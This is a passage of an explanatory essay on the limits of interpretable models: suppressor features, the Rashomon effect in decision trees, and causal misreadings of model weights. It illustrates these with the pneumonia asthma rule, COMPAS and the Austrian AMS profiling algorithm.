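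Generalized additive models (GAMs) have the same problem. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) show in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* that a GAM can give a suppressor its own curve. If normal blood pressure rose slowly until 50 and quickly afterwards, the curve for age would fall slowly and then quickly. A reader would probably take this for a discovery about ageing and the disease. The paper proposes a correction, PatternGAM, which keeps the shape of each curve but rescales it with a logistic regression on that feature alone, so the curve of a pure suppressor becomes flat.

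Clark and colleagues also applied PatternGAM to real data, including hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database. In slides on this work, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026) report that the model of patient deaths used one feature that was uninformative about death. Another feature was somewhat informative, but the model used it in the direction opposite to its association with death. Such a feature may be especially misleading, because a reader would get the direction of that association wrong.

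*Explainable AI needs formalization* also names decision trees as models that readers cannot interpret without knowing how the features are related, but its worked examples are all linear. It is easy to construct one for a tree. Suppose that being old raises blood pressure by one level, the disease raises it by one level, and half of the old and half of the young are ill. A tree can then classify everyone correctly:

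- Level 0: healthy.
- Level 2: ill.
- Level 1 and old: healthy.
- Level 1 and young: ill.

Someone who follows only the last path might think that young people are at higher risk. Still, the tree makes this mistake easier to avoid than the linear formula does, because it uses age only for patients at level 1. The usual tree-growing algorithms also gain nothing by splitting on a pure suppressor first, since that split alone would not separate the ill from the healthy.

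### Used by the model or informative about the outcome

Defenders of simple models can reply that the weight on x2 describes the model accurately, because the model does subtract x2. Without the subtraction, its output would be s + d, with a mean squared error of 1, which is no better than predicting the average for everyone. On this view, the formula doesn't mislead readers about the model, and a method that gives x2 an importance of zero leaves out half of the calculation.

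This reply is right about the model, but it also shows that the word "uninformative" is ambiguous. The heartbeat alone gives no information about the signal, but combined with the reading from x1 it gives a great deal. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether x2 is important. Whether the weight or the activation pattern is more useful depends on what a reader wants to know.

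An auditor can use the weight to check whether the model uses age. The activation pattern is more useful for checking whether older people get higher scores, since it measures how age and the scores vary together. In the blood pressure example, the model uses age to keep it from affecting the scores, so older people don't get higher ones. Removing age would make the model worse, because on blood pressure alone, the average healthy 80-year-old (140) would look more ill than the average 30-year-old with the disease (135).

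A doctor who has a patient's blood pressure reading can use the weight on age to see how much the patient's age changes what the reading means. But a doctor deciding whom to invite for a blood pressure test would be wrong to use the same weight as a reason to invite younger people first.

A scientist looking for the origins of the disease needs features related to it, so the activation pattern is the better starting point. Haufe and his co-authors describe an extreme case in which a surgeon uses a model's weights to decide where to cut, and could remove the wrong tissue while leaving in what needed to come out. For a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals, accurate predictions matter more than where the signals come from, so the heartbeat sensor should stay.

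We know less about how often suppressors mislead scientists in practice, because most of the evidence comes from artificial data. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, tested the warning under more realistic conditions. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in the brain of a resting epilepsy patient and added an artificial signal to some of the recordings, varying the signal's strength and the number of electrodes that carried it. They then trained two kinds of linear model to detect the signal. Electrodes without the signal sometimes ranked too high, mainly when the signal was weak, but in most cases they were unlikely to be among the ten with the largest weights. Testing each electrode separately also produced false alarms, so looking at one feature at a time isn't fully reliable either.

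The study is reassuring but limited. It used the background activity of one patient, and most electrodes carried the signal, so few were left that could rank too high by mistake. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can be trusted in some cases to show where the signal is. They add that researchers cannot easily tell whether they are facing such a case, and suggest comparing several models with tests of single features. This would at least reveal any feature that has a large weight in the model but no association of its own with the outcome.

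## What does one simple model show when many predict equally well?

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda suggest comparing several models, and researchers can usually find them easily. The weights of correlated features change when researchers apply the same method to a new sample, but even a single sample usually supports many formulas or trees that predict about equally well and describe the outcome differently. Readers normally see only the one that someone chose to publish.

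Breiman (2001) called the existence of many models that predict about equally well the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses of a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories. His simplest example is a researcher who has 30 features and wants the best linear formula with five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five, and usually many of the resulting formulas have a squared error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman writes out three possible formulas of this kind, and only one feature appears in more than one of them.

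### A trillion good trees

The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind whose performance is within a stated margin of the best. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) scores each decision tree by its share of misclassified training cases plus λ for each leaf, which is the sum that sparse-tree algorithms minimise. The set contains every tree whose score is at most (1 + ε) times the best score, where ε is the margin. The paper's algorithm, TreeFARMS, was the first to list all of these trees for real data. It builds trees piece by piece and discards a partial tree once the score of its finished part exceeds the limit. On the COMPAS re-arrest data from Florida, with λ = 0.005 and a margin of 15%, the set contains about a trillion trees.

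That number depends heavily on the margin, and 15% is wide. Suppose the best tree has four leaves and misclassifies 33% of defendants, so its score is 0.35. The limit is then 0.4025, and a four-leaf tree that misclassifies 38% is still included. Roughly 45% of the defendants in these data were re-arrested, so predicting "no re-arrest" for everyone would misclassify 45%. The set therefore includes trees whose improvement over that prediction is about 40% smaller than the best tree's.

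Many of the trillion trees are also near-copies of each other. A tree that matches the best one's error rate could have as many as 14 leaves and stay under the limit. The spare leaves can come from questions that don't change any predictions, such as one that divides a group in two but makes the same prediction for both halves. Asking the same questions in a different order also produces a new tree. The number of different sets of predictions must therefore be much smaller than a trillion.

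A single tree can mislead readers even if only one other tree scores as well, provided the two differ substantially. In an invented example, tree A predicts re-arrest for anyone with more than two prior offences. It has two leaves and an error rate of 34.5%. Tree B predicts re-arrest for people under 25 with at least one prior offence and for people 25 or older with more than four. It has four leaves and an error rate of 33.5%. With a penalty of λ = 0.005 per leaf added to the error rate, both trees score 0.355.

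Both trees predict a re-arrest for a 23-year-old with five prior offences, but A's prediction depends only on the offences, while B's also depends on his age. A judge who had seen only A might think that age has nothing to do with re-arrest. For a 23-year-old with one prior offence, A predicts no re-arrest, but B predicts a re-arrest.

Suppose the trees disagree about 110 of every 1,000 defendants. Exactly one tree is right in each of these cases, and the error rates imply that B classifies 60 of them correctly and A classifies 50. For all 110 defendants, the outcome depends on which tree the court adopted, and the scores gave the court no reason to prefer either. A defendant cannot tell from the adopted tree that the other one exists.

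### When a few cases change the tree

Breiman found that if he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same error on new cases. The usual tree-growing algorithms are prone to this because they choose one question at a time. If asking about prior offences first would remove 200 errors and asking about age first would remove 198, leaving out a few defendants can reverse the order. The algorithm then divides people into different groups, and it may choose different questions for each group at every later step.

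An algorithm that searches for the best whole tree can also switch between trees with similar scores. Removing 1% of cases changes any tree's error rate by at most about one percentage point, so the new best tree can have been at most about two points worse than the old one before the removal. That is 5.6% worse if the best score was 0.355. Xin and colleagues prove a general version of this and illustrate it with a survey about restaurant coupons. After they removed 1% of the cases, trees that had scored well mostly still did, although the best tree could be a different one. They conclude that good sparse trees are robust. That is true of the trees' performance, but it is little help to a reader who wants to know which questions matter.

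Breiman also describes showing a large decision tree to Colorado judges in the late 1970s. The tree came from his study of why criminal cases took so long, which used the state's court records. One of its questions was whether a case came from "District N", where delays were longer. As he left, he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

He tells the story to show how easy trees are to understand, and he gives them an A+ for interpretability. But he doesn't report whether the question about District N would still have been in the tree if 3% of the cases had been removed. The judge took that question as confirmation of something he already believed about his colleagues.

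### Different algorithms draw different curves

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) used several algorithms to train generalized additive models (GAMs) on the same ten data sets. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Four of the algorithms had nearly identical average accuracy, between 86.4% and 86.6%.

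The models' curves differed far more than their accuracies. On the COMPAS data, a model made of smooth curves showed a strong effect of race, while a greedy variant of the explainable boosting machine showed almost none. Their accuracies were 74.3% and 74.5%, a difference much smaller than the variation between training runs. The smooth model also showed risk rising steeply with length of stay, but the curve from a third algorithm, which penalises changes in a curve, was flat.

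The models differ over race because their algorithms choose which feature to update in different ways. The greedy variant always improves the curve that reduces the error most, so a feature with modest influence gets a flat or nearly flat curve if stronger, correlated features can reduce the same error. The standard explainable boosting machine takes the features in turn, and it showed a much larger effect of race. The greedy model's flat curve for race does not prove that the data contain no racial bias, since other features may act as proxies for race.

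Chang and colleagues also found that the greedy variant, which relies on fewer features, does worse for some rare groups. On the COMPAS data, they compared the two versions using a loss that penalises confident wrong probabilities. The greedy variant's loss was 0.5% higher than the standard version's overall and 6.5% higher for the 31 Asian defendants, but 2.3% lower for the 11 Native American defendants. These groups are too small to support firm conclusions.

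Census data on the incomes of 32,561 people are somewhat better evidence. There the greedy variant's loss was 5.3% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". The increase was close to the average for Black and Asian people, whose groups were larger. So in these data, relying on few features seems to increase loss, mainly for the smallest groups. Using more features also has a drawback, because a GAM with too many curves may overwhelm a doctor, as Rudin and colleagues warn.

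A smooth curve can also hide problems in the data. In a model of deaths in intensive care, one feature measured how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Doctors often skipped this test for healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average value, 332. Two algorithms showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332, which might lead a careful reader to discover the problem. The smooth curve could not drop so suddenly, so it bent over a wide range and understated the risk for patients whose values really were between 300 and 600.

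Jagged curves can also be wrong. The explainable boosting machine showed dips in risk at systolic blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225. At least some of these dips may come from the algorithm, because when Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based algorithms still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. Chang and colleagues also suggest, plausibly, that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds.

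### One function, several sets of effects

A GAM with terms for pairs of features has another ambiguity, which arises even when there is only one model and the features are uncorrelated. Suppose a risk score gives 4 points to patients who have both diabetes and kidney disease, and 0 points to everyone else. All of these versions produce exactly that score:

| Version | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Term for the pair |
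|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 for both |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | −4 for either or both |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 2 for exactly one, 8 for both |

From the diabetes column, a reader would conclude that diabetes alone is harmless in version 1, dangerous in version 2 and protective in version 3. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar example to argue that people should fix a rule for dividing up such effects before interpreting them.

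Their rule gives the single features as much of the effect as possible. The algorithm subtracts the average of each row and column from a pair's table of values and adds those averages to the single-feature effects. It repeats this until every row and column averages zero, without changing the predictions. If the two diseases are independent and half of all patients have each, all three versions become the same model, in which diabetes adds 2 points on average.

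However, the answer depends on how many of the patients have kidney disease. If only 10% did, diabetes would add just 0.4 points on average, although each patient's score would be the same as before. Lengerich and colleagues accept this and say the averages should be taken over the true population, which analysts seldom know.

The correction can have a large effect on real models. For house prices in California, the uncorrected term for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and the correction fixed this. On the COMPAS data, it reversed the sign of many single-feature effects in a model built from boosted trees. Methods that fit the single-feature curves before adding pairs leave less for the correction to change, but even there the curve for one blood test changed noticeably.

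### Choosing from the set

Breiman's remedy was to combine many models. He describes logistic models of toxic chemicals, each limited to four of 15 features. Their combined predictions were more accurate and more stable than those of the best single model. Random forests apply the same idea to decision trees, but he gave them an F for interpretability.

Defenders of simple models draw almost the opposite lesson from the Rashomon effect. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that it prevents modellers from determining which model generated the data, but argues that if many models are good, some may well be simpler or fairer than the one an algorithm happens to return.

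*Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) describes an "interaction bottleneck" in the usual way of developing a model. An algorithm returns one model, a doctor objects to part of it, the developer retrains it, and the doctor finds something else to object to. With the whole set of trees that predict equally well, the doctor can filter out every tree that contradicts medical knowledge.

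Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, show how this could work for fairness. They listed the ten million best-scoring trees for a data set and calculated, for each tree, how much the share of positive cases it correctly identifies differs between two groups. Users can then see how much accuracy they would lose by choosing a tree with a smaller gap. This is an advantage over accepting whichever tree comes out first, but the chosen tree still needs to be tested on new people, because some of the ten million will have a small gap in this data set by luck.

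If several decision trees predict equally well and doctors pick one because it agrees with what they already believe, that agreement is not evidence that they are right. A later reader who doesn't know how the tree was chosen may take it as independent confirmation of those beliefs.

### Importance across many models

Analysts can calculate how much each tree in the set relies on a feature and report the lowest and highest values, instead of choosing one tree. Xin and colleagues did this for a survey about coupons for bars. Two features that recorded how often people went to bars were the most important in every good tree, which is a much stronger finding than seeing them in one tree. On the COMPAS data, features that counted prior offences were very important in some good trees, but this does not mean that every good tree needs any particular one of them.

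The range of a feature's importance across models that predict equally well can change with the sample. To account for this, Donnelly and colleagues proposed the Rashomon importance distribution in 2023. They repeat the calculation on resampled data and report how the feature's importance varies across both models and samples.

Arslan and colleagues tested how many trees an analyst needs to judge which features matter. They measured a feature's importance by how much the scores worsened when the algorithm had to work without it, and used the 10,000 best trees as the reference. With only the best tree, the five most important features largely matched the reference in 19 of 29 data sets, but the full ranking was close in only 5. With 100 trees, these numbers rose to 26 and 17. A single tree therefore often identifies the main features, though not their order. Even this slightly overstates what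 readers can learn from the tree, because the measure requires a new search without the feature, which they can't do by looking at the tree.

Computing these sets used to be slow. SORTeD, the algorithm by Arslan and colleagues, lists trees from best to worst, so users can stop whenever they have enough. In their tests it was up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS. PRAXIS, which Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) present in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, is faster still because it settles for an approximation. For each possible question, it quickly builds a decent tree below that question and discards the question if the resulting score is over the limit. Every tree it returns belongs in the set, but it can miss some. These are some of its results with λ = 0.02 and a margin of 3%:

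| Data set | Cases | Yes-or-no features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 553 seconds | 683 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Churn (lost customers) | 5,000 | 472 | did not finish | 34 hours | 35 seconds |

PRAXIS found more than 98% of the trees on average where Heile and colleagues could compare it with the complete set. Their results are less favorable to SORTeD than those in its own paper. TreeFARMS finished on only four of the 24 data sets in their main comparison, but it beat SORTeD on three of those four, all of which had many cases.

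### What happens to simplicity?

Speed doesn't help people read the results. Reading a trillion trees at one per second would take more than 30,000 years, and Arslan and colleagues consider even sets of more than a million impractical to analyse. People instead see a plot or table that software has calculated from the set, and they have to trust that summary much as they would a post-hoc explanation of a black box.

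The tree that a court or hospital adopts remains as easy to use, and anyone can still check its prediction for a particular person. Studying the whole set of trees that predict equally well makes things more complicated only for people who want to learn about defendants or patients, and they could not reliably do that from one tree anyway.

Summaries of the set can also mislead. If a court told a defendant what share of the good trees predict a re-arrest, near-copies would distort that share, because a tree with a thousand trivial variants would be counted a thousand times. Near-copies also distort the average importance of a variable across the set, but not its lowest and highest values.

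The court could instead report whether any good tree predicts the opposite. With a margin of 15%, at least one would for almost every defendant. Adding three leaves to a tree can single out a group of 3% of defendants and reverse their prediction, which raises the tree's score by at most 0.045. A tree that started at 0.35 would then score at most 0.395, still under the limit of 0.4025.

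## Does a weight say what would happen if the feature changed?

Suppose every good decision tree for predicting re-arrest used the defendant's employment status, and no other feature could replace it. A court would know that employment helps predict re-arrest, but not whether finding jobs for defendants would reduce re-arrests.

For a yes-or-no feature, the court would be confusing two quantities:

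predictive difference = average outcome of people who have the feature − average outcome of people who don't

causal effect = average outcome if everyone had the feature − average outcome if nobody had it

The predictive difference compares different people, while the causal effect compares the same people under two conditions, only one of which each person experiences. If a coin toss decided who got a job, the two would differ only by chance. But in ordinary court records, people with jobs also differ from people without them in health, addiction and much else, and a model's weight adjusts only for the differences that someone recorded and included in the model.

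Anyone can change one input in an open formula and recalculate, so it is easy to mistake the change in the prediction for what would happen to the outcome if the feature changed. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls this change in the prediction a model intervention effect and describes it as inherently an association. The paper gives conditions under which the effect does indicate that the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, and notes that unobserved features limit this interpretation.

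### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s, at several American institutions, that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which is cheaper and also safer for them, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set, they ranked a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

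The project also tested a program that learned rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but according to Caruana and colleagues, the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

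This explanation came from the doctors' experience. None of the 46 features in the data that Caruana and colleagues later analysed records intensive care, and they report no comparison between asthma patients who received it and those who did not. The abstract of a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, is more cautious. In it, doctors say that these patients "probably" went straight to hospital. In the slides from a later talk, *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

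An example with invented numbers shows how the reversal could happen. Suppose pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma, asthma doubles that risk, and intensive care cuts it by three quarters. Suppose also that every asthma patient gets intensive care and nobody else does.

| Patients | Care | Risk of death | In the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | Ordinary | 10% | Yes |
| With asthma | Ordinary | 20% | No |
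| With asthma | Intensive | 5% | Yes |

A logistic model trained on these records gives asthma a weight of about −0.75, which is the log-odds of 5% minus the log-odds of 10%. If asthma patients had received ordinary care, the weight would have been about +0.81.

The weight of −0.75 is correct for some purposes. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a set of slides (Caruana, 2022), calls the pneumonia model right for insurers, who need to know how many patients will die under the care they get. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would choose the asthma patients first. Of every 1,000 asthma patients it sent home, 200 would die, compared with 50 if they were treated in intensive care. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the danger, because those patients would have received the same care.

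A causal reading of the weight is partly right in this example, because asthma does lower a patient's risk as long as it gets the patient into intensive care. But the hospital was planning to change the care, which was not a feature of the model, so no weight in the formula could show how that change would affect a patient's risk.

### What the project did about it

The project's members assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma patients or deleting the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example of another such problem, since pregnant women with pneumonia may also receive more aggressive treatment. The members chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers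 risk, but anyone could correct that model by changing the sign of one weight or setting the weight to zero.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. They trained a generalized additive model (GAM) with ten added terms for pairs of features. It ranked patients correctly 85.7% of the time, slightly more often than logistic regression (84.3%) and a random forest (84.6%). Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suggested deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it.

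Changing the asthma weight by hand and retraining the model without the asthma column both have problems. With the invented numbers, setting the weight to zero raises an asthma patient's predicted risk from 5% to 10%, but the risk under ordinary care is 20%. A weight of +0.81 would give the right answer, but the records contain no asthma patients under ordinary care, so the number would have to come from the doctors. The model with that weight would also look worse in a test on past patients, because it would predict 20% for a group in which 5% died. If the developers instead deleted the asthma column and retrained the model, a correlated feature such as wheezing might receive part of the negative weight.

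### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Statisticians show which causal interpretation they intend by drawing diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Whether a model should include another variable depends on that variable's position in the diagram.

A *confounder* is a common cause of the feature and the outcome:

HIV ← smoking → stroke

In one example, smoking raises the risk of stroke and also of HIV infection, perhaps by weakening the immune system. If a model of stroke risk leaves out smoking, the weight on HIV includes some of smoking's effect on stroke risk. Adding smoking to the model corrects this.

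A *mediator* lies on the path from the feature to the outcome:

degree → managerial job → salary

Suppose a further arrow runs directly from the degree to the salary, and the formula is

salary = 20,000 + 2,000 × degree + 10,000 × managerial job

If a degree raises the chance of a managerial job from 20% to 60%, it raises the average salary by 2,000 + 0.4 × 10,000 = 6,000. Someone who took the degree's weight of 2,000 as its full effect on salary would miss two thirds of that effect. Because the model includes the job as a separate feature, the degree's weight leaves out the increase that comes through managerial jobs.

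A *collider* is a common effect, a point where two arrows meet:

age → smoking ← stress → stroke

Suppose half of all people are old and, independently, half are under stress. Everyone who is old or stressed smokes, and nobody else does. Only stress causes strokes, and it adds 4 percentage points to the risk. Young smokers are then all stressed, but only half of the old smokers are, so the old smokers' risk is 2 points lower on average. A model with age and smoking but without stress would deduct 2 points for old age, which has no effect at all. Dropping smoking from the model would bring the weight on age back to zero. (Blood pressure was a collider in the suppressor example, where both age and the disease raised it.)

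Adding features can therefore make a weight more or less causal. As with hypertension and apnoea, the records alone usually cannot settle which.

### The Table 2 fallacy

In medical papers, the first table often describes the participants and the second lists the weights from a regression. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, warn against reading all the numbers in the second table in the same way. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke within ten years:

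log-odds of stroke = b₀ + b₁ × HIV + b₂ × smoking + b₃ × age

They assume that age affects smoking, HIV and stroke, that smoking affects HIV and stroke, and that HIV affects stroke. If nothing else interferes, b₁ is the total effect of HIV on the log-odds of stroke, which is what the study set out to measure. But b₂ leaves out smoking's effect through HIV, and b₃ leaves out age's effect through smoking or HIV. All three numbers are valid causal effects, but many readers would take them all for total effects.

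The problem gets worse if an unmeasured factor, such as stress, affects both smoking and stroke. The weight on HIV remains valid, because adjusting for smoking and age blocks every path from stress to HIV. But the weight on smoking now includes some of the effect of stress. The weight on age is also wrong, because smoking is now a collider, a variable affected by both age and stress. The researchers cannot fix this by leaving smoking out, because they need it to get the weight on HIV right.

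Terms for pairs of features can mislead in the same way. HIV might appear more dangerous among smokers only because more of them are under stress. Persuading people to quit smoking would then not make HIV less dangerous.

Westreich and Greenland found the problem in a study of violence at work and the use of psychiatric drugs. Its second table gave the estimate for violence alongside those for sex, age, education, income and living with a partner, and the text did not explain that these estimates might need different interpretations.

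One remedy Westreich and Greenland propose is to fit a separate model for each question. The model for HIV would include smoking and age, the model for smoking would leave out HIV, and the model for age would contain only age. *Reflection on modern methods*, which discusses whether chemotherapy causes blood clots, also says that each cause generally needs its own model. A guide for stroke researchers, *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, goes further and calls the weights of the adjustment features "not worth reporting". Westreich and Greenland see some use for these weights, for example to judge how far off another study could be if it never measured smoking, but want researchers to label them as direct effects.

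The algorithm that builds a scoring system chooses features that improve prediction, so there may be no weight in the table with a causal meaning. In the stroke study, by contrast, the researchers chose the other features so that one particular weight would have a causal meaning. Westreich and Greenland also suspect that some researchers use less flexible and less valid models than they could because they want a simple table.

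### How common are causal readings?

*Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy* reports that interpreting the weights of confounders is still common in published research, and illustrates the problem with data on nearly three million births in California. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* also reports that researchers commonly do this, and advises them not to.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* looked for a related mistake in 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, two popular post-hoc methods that assign each feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. In 42% of the papers, the researchers drew conclusions about the data, not just about the model. Some of these conclusions sound causal, for example that a feature has a positive "impact" on the outcome, or that hotel managers should plan their services around the factors the method identified. But the 42% also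 includes claims that one feature is merely more important than another, so it doesn't measure how many papers made causal claims.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists misreadings of post-hoc methods found in published papers. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the number the method assigned to that feature. This is true of the weights in a linear model, but readers who replace "prediction" with "outcome" turn it into a causal claim that may be false.

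In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) report an experiment with lay readers. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. A control group heard nothing about AI. Another group learned that an AI system used nine factors and predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third also got an explanation for each factor, such as "If Tom had owned an office plant, the AI system would have predicted" a salary of at least £30,000. The other factors included having an advanced degree, owning a smart watch and renting a penthouse.

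Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend each change to Tom "with the hope of increasing his salary". The group that saw explanations gave significantly higher ratings than the other two groups. But it did not consider the factors better predictors of salary than the prediction-only group did. The explanations therefore seem to have changed people's beliefs about causes, but not their beliefs about how well the factors predict salary.

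The effect was small and appeared for factors such as the office plant, but not for the degree or the choice between public and private sector, which people already recommended strongly. A second experiment with 271 people found the effect again, and a note that AI systems learn correlations, which may not be causal, reduced it.

Tom's advisers saw ready-made "if" sentences, which may suggest causes more strongly than a column of weights does, but readers of a points table can easily make such sentences themselves. The experiment also used a familiar subject, as most people have firm opinions about office plants. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large where people know less.

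Readers may understand what an explanation states and still draw wrong conclusions from it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that participants understood the stated content of feature importance scores better than that of several other kinds of explanation. It concludes that researchers who test this understanding must also measure what people wrongly read into an explanation.

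### Advice to applicants

Lenders and employers often have to tell people why they turned them down, and an open formula makes it easy to add what would have changed the decision. Following this advice can raise an applicant's score without making them more likely to repay the loan or do the job well.

Suppose 95% of borrowers with a savings account repay their loans, compared with 85% of those without one, and a lender requires a predicted repayment rate of at least 90%. Having an account doesn't affect repayment, but people with steady incomes are more likely both to open one and to repay. A refused applicant reads the lender's formula, opens an account with £1 and gets the loan. The lender now expects a 5% risk of default, but the applicant's risk is still 15%, and a default would hurt them both.

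The advice got the applicant a loan, which may be all he wanted, but it would harm him if he took it as a way to become able to afford one. It can also harm other borrowers. If enough people follow the advice to double the number of account holders, the repayment rate among them falls to 90%. When the lender refits the model, the weight on savings accounts shrinks, and the original savers get lower scores even though they haven't changed.

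The formula may also omit something that would help borrowers repay. If a debt counselling course improved repayment but few borrowers in the records had taken one, a sparse model would probably leave course attendance out.

### A negative weight for women in Austria

The Austrian public employment service (AMS) planned to estimate the job prospects of everyone registered as unemployed. Bachberger-Strolz, in *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, traces the idea to about 2015, when unemployment was rising faster than the budget for helping people back to work. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, published the method and its formula, a logistic regression in which being a woman had a negative weight.

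The service's supporters could defend the weight as a description of the labour market. Women had found work less often than men with otherwise the same recorded features, and leaving this out of the model would not make employers treat them any better. Critics think a public agency that builds this disadvantage into its decisions helps to continue it. *Jedem Arbeitslosen das Seine?*, an opinion piece in the Wiener Zeitung, describes the tension well, noting that labour market statistics are meant to depict people's circumstances, whereas employment agencies try to change them.

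The weight cannot settle this dispute, because it would be the same whether the gap came from discrimination by employers or from something else the records omit. It also doesn't measure the whole gap. The AMS listed care duties, previous occupation and employment history among the other features, and described employment history as the strongest. If women have shorter work histories because employers passed them over or because they cared for children, that part of the disadvantage is included in other weights. Readers who treat the weight as the whole gap commit the Table 2 fallacy again, and would underestimate how much worse women's prospects are.

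The model may not have a single weight for women. The digital-rights group epicenter.works has published a version that estimates the chance of at least 90 days of employment within seven months. This version contains terms for every pair of its 12 features and for many larger combinations, so the estimated difference between a woman's prospects and a man's depends on her age, education and career.

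The negative weight for women could also either increase or reduce the help they get. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* explains that the service wanted to sort people into groups with high, medium and low prospects and give the most support to the medium group. A lower score could move a woman from the high group to the medium one, where she would get more help, or from the medium group to the low one, where she would get less.

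To decide who should get a training course, the service would need to know how much the course helps each person, just as the hospital needed to know the effect of intensive care. Suppose that without the course 40% of women and 50% of men find work. If the course raises both figures to 55%, women gain 15 percentage points and men gain 5. If it raises them to 45% for women and 65% for men, women gain 5 points and men gain 15. A model trained on people who took no course would have the same weight on sex in both cases.

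The service was to make the system compulsory for its advisers from January 2021, according to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court. The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, arguing that it had no legal basis and amounted to prohibited automated profiling. A lower court sided with the service that December, but the highest court ordered a new review. On 1 September 2025, the lower court again ruled for the service, because advisers could overrule the computer and made the final decision. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court allowed no ordinary appeal, although the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

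Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reads the ruling as support for the system's continued use. But the service had to delete the system and its data in 2020, and its head, Johannes Kopf, told reporters that it would not revive the project. According to these accounts, the courts decided how much a computed score influenced advisers, but not whether the weight for women was fair.

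### Would a reader notice an error that looks plausible?

Defenders of simple models can point to the pneumonia project as a success. Someone read a rule about asthma, took it to the doctors and learned why it was dangerous. The neural networks had probably learned the same pattern, but no one could have detected it from their high accuracy. If the project had used only black-box models, hospitals might have started sending asthma patients home.

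This is a strong argument for readable models, but the doctors noticed the rule because it contradicted what they already knew. Small changes to the invented numbers would have kept it hidden. If two thirds of the asthma patients, chosen at random, had received intensive care, their average risk would have been 10%, the same as everyone else's. Asthma's weight would have been zero, and a sparse model would have left it out. If half had received intensive care, their average risk would have been 12.5%, and the weight would have been about +0.25. A doctor would probably have approved of a positive weight for a known danger, but the risk for an asthma patient sent home would still have been 20%.

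The real data contain evidence that readers miss such patterns. In the 2015 model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death. Caruana and colleagues again suspect that these patients received earlier and more aggressive care, and report that the original project had not recognised either pattern. The asthma pattern had already alarmed its members, and they had chosen logistic regression because they could read it. If that model had the same two patterns, which seems likely, they overlooked weights they could have read. Caruana's 2022 slides add heart disease and obstructed airways as further examples.

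Experts are also good at explaining whatever they see. The 2015 model's risk curve for age jumped at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement at around 65 might have changed people's activity, insurance or access to care, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. They also say the second jump may be an artefact of the model. They present these as possibilities and warn that it is "tempting" to interpret readable models causally. A less careful reader could easily accept the first explanation that sounds right.

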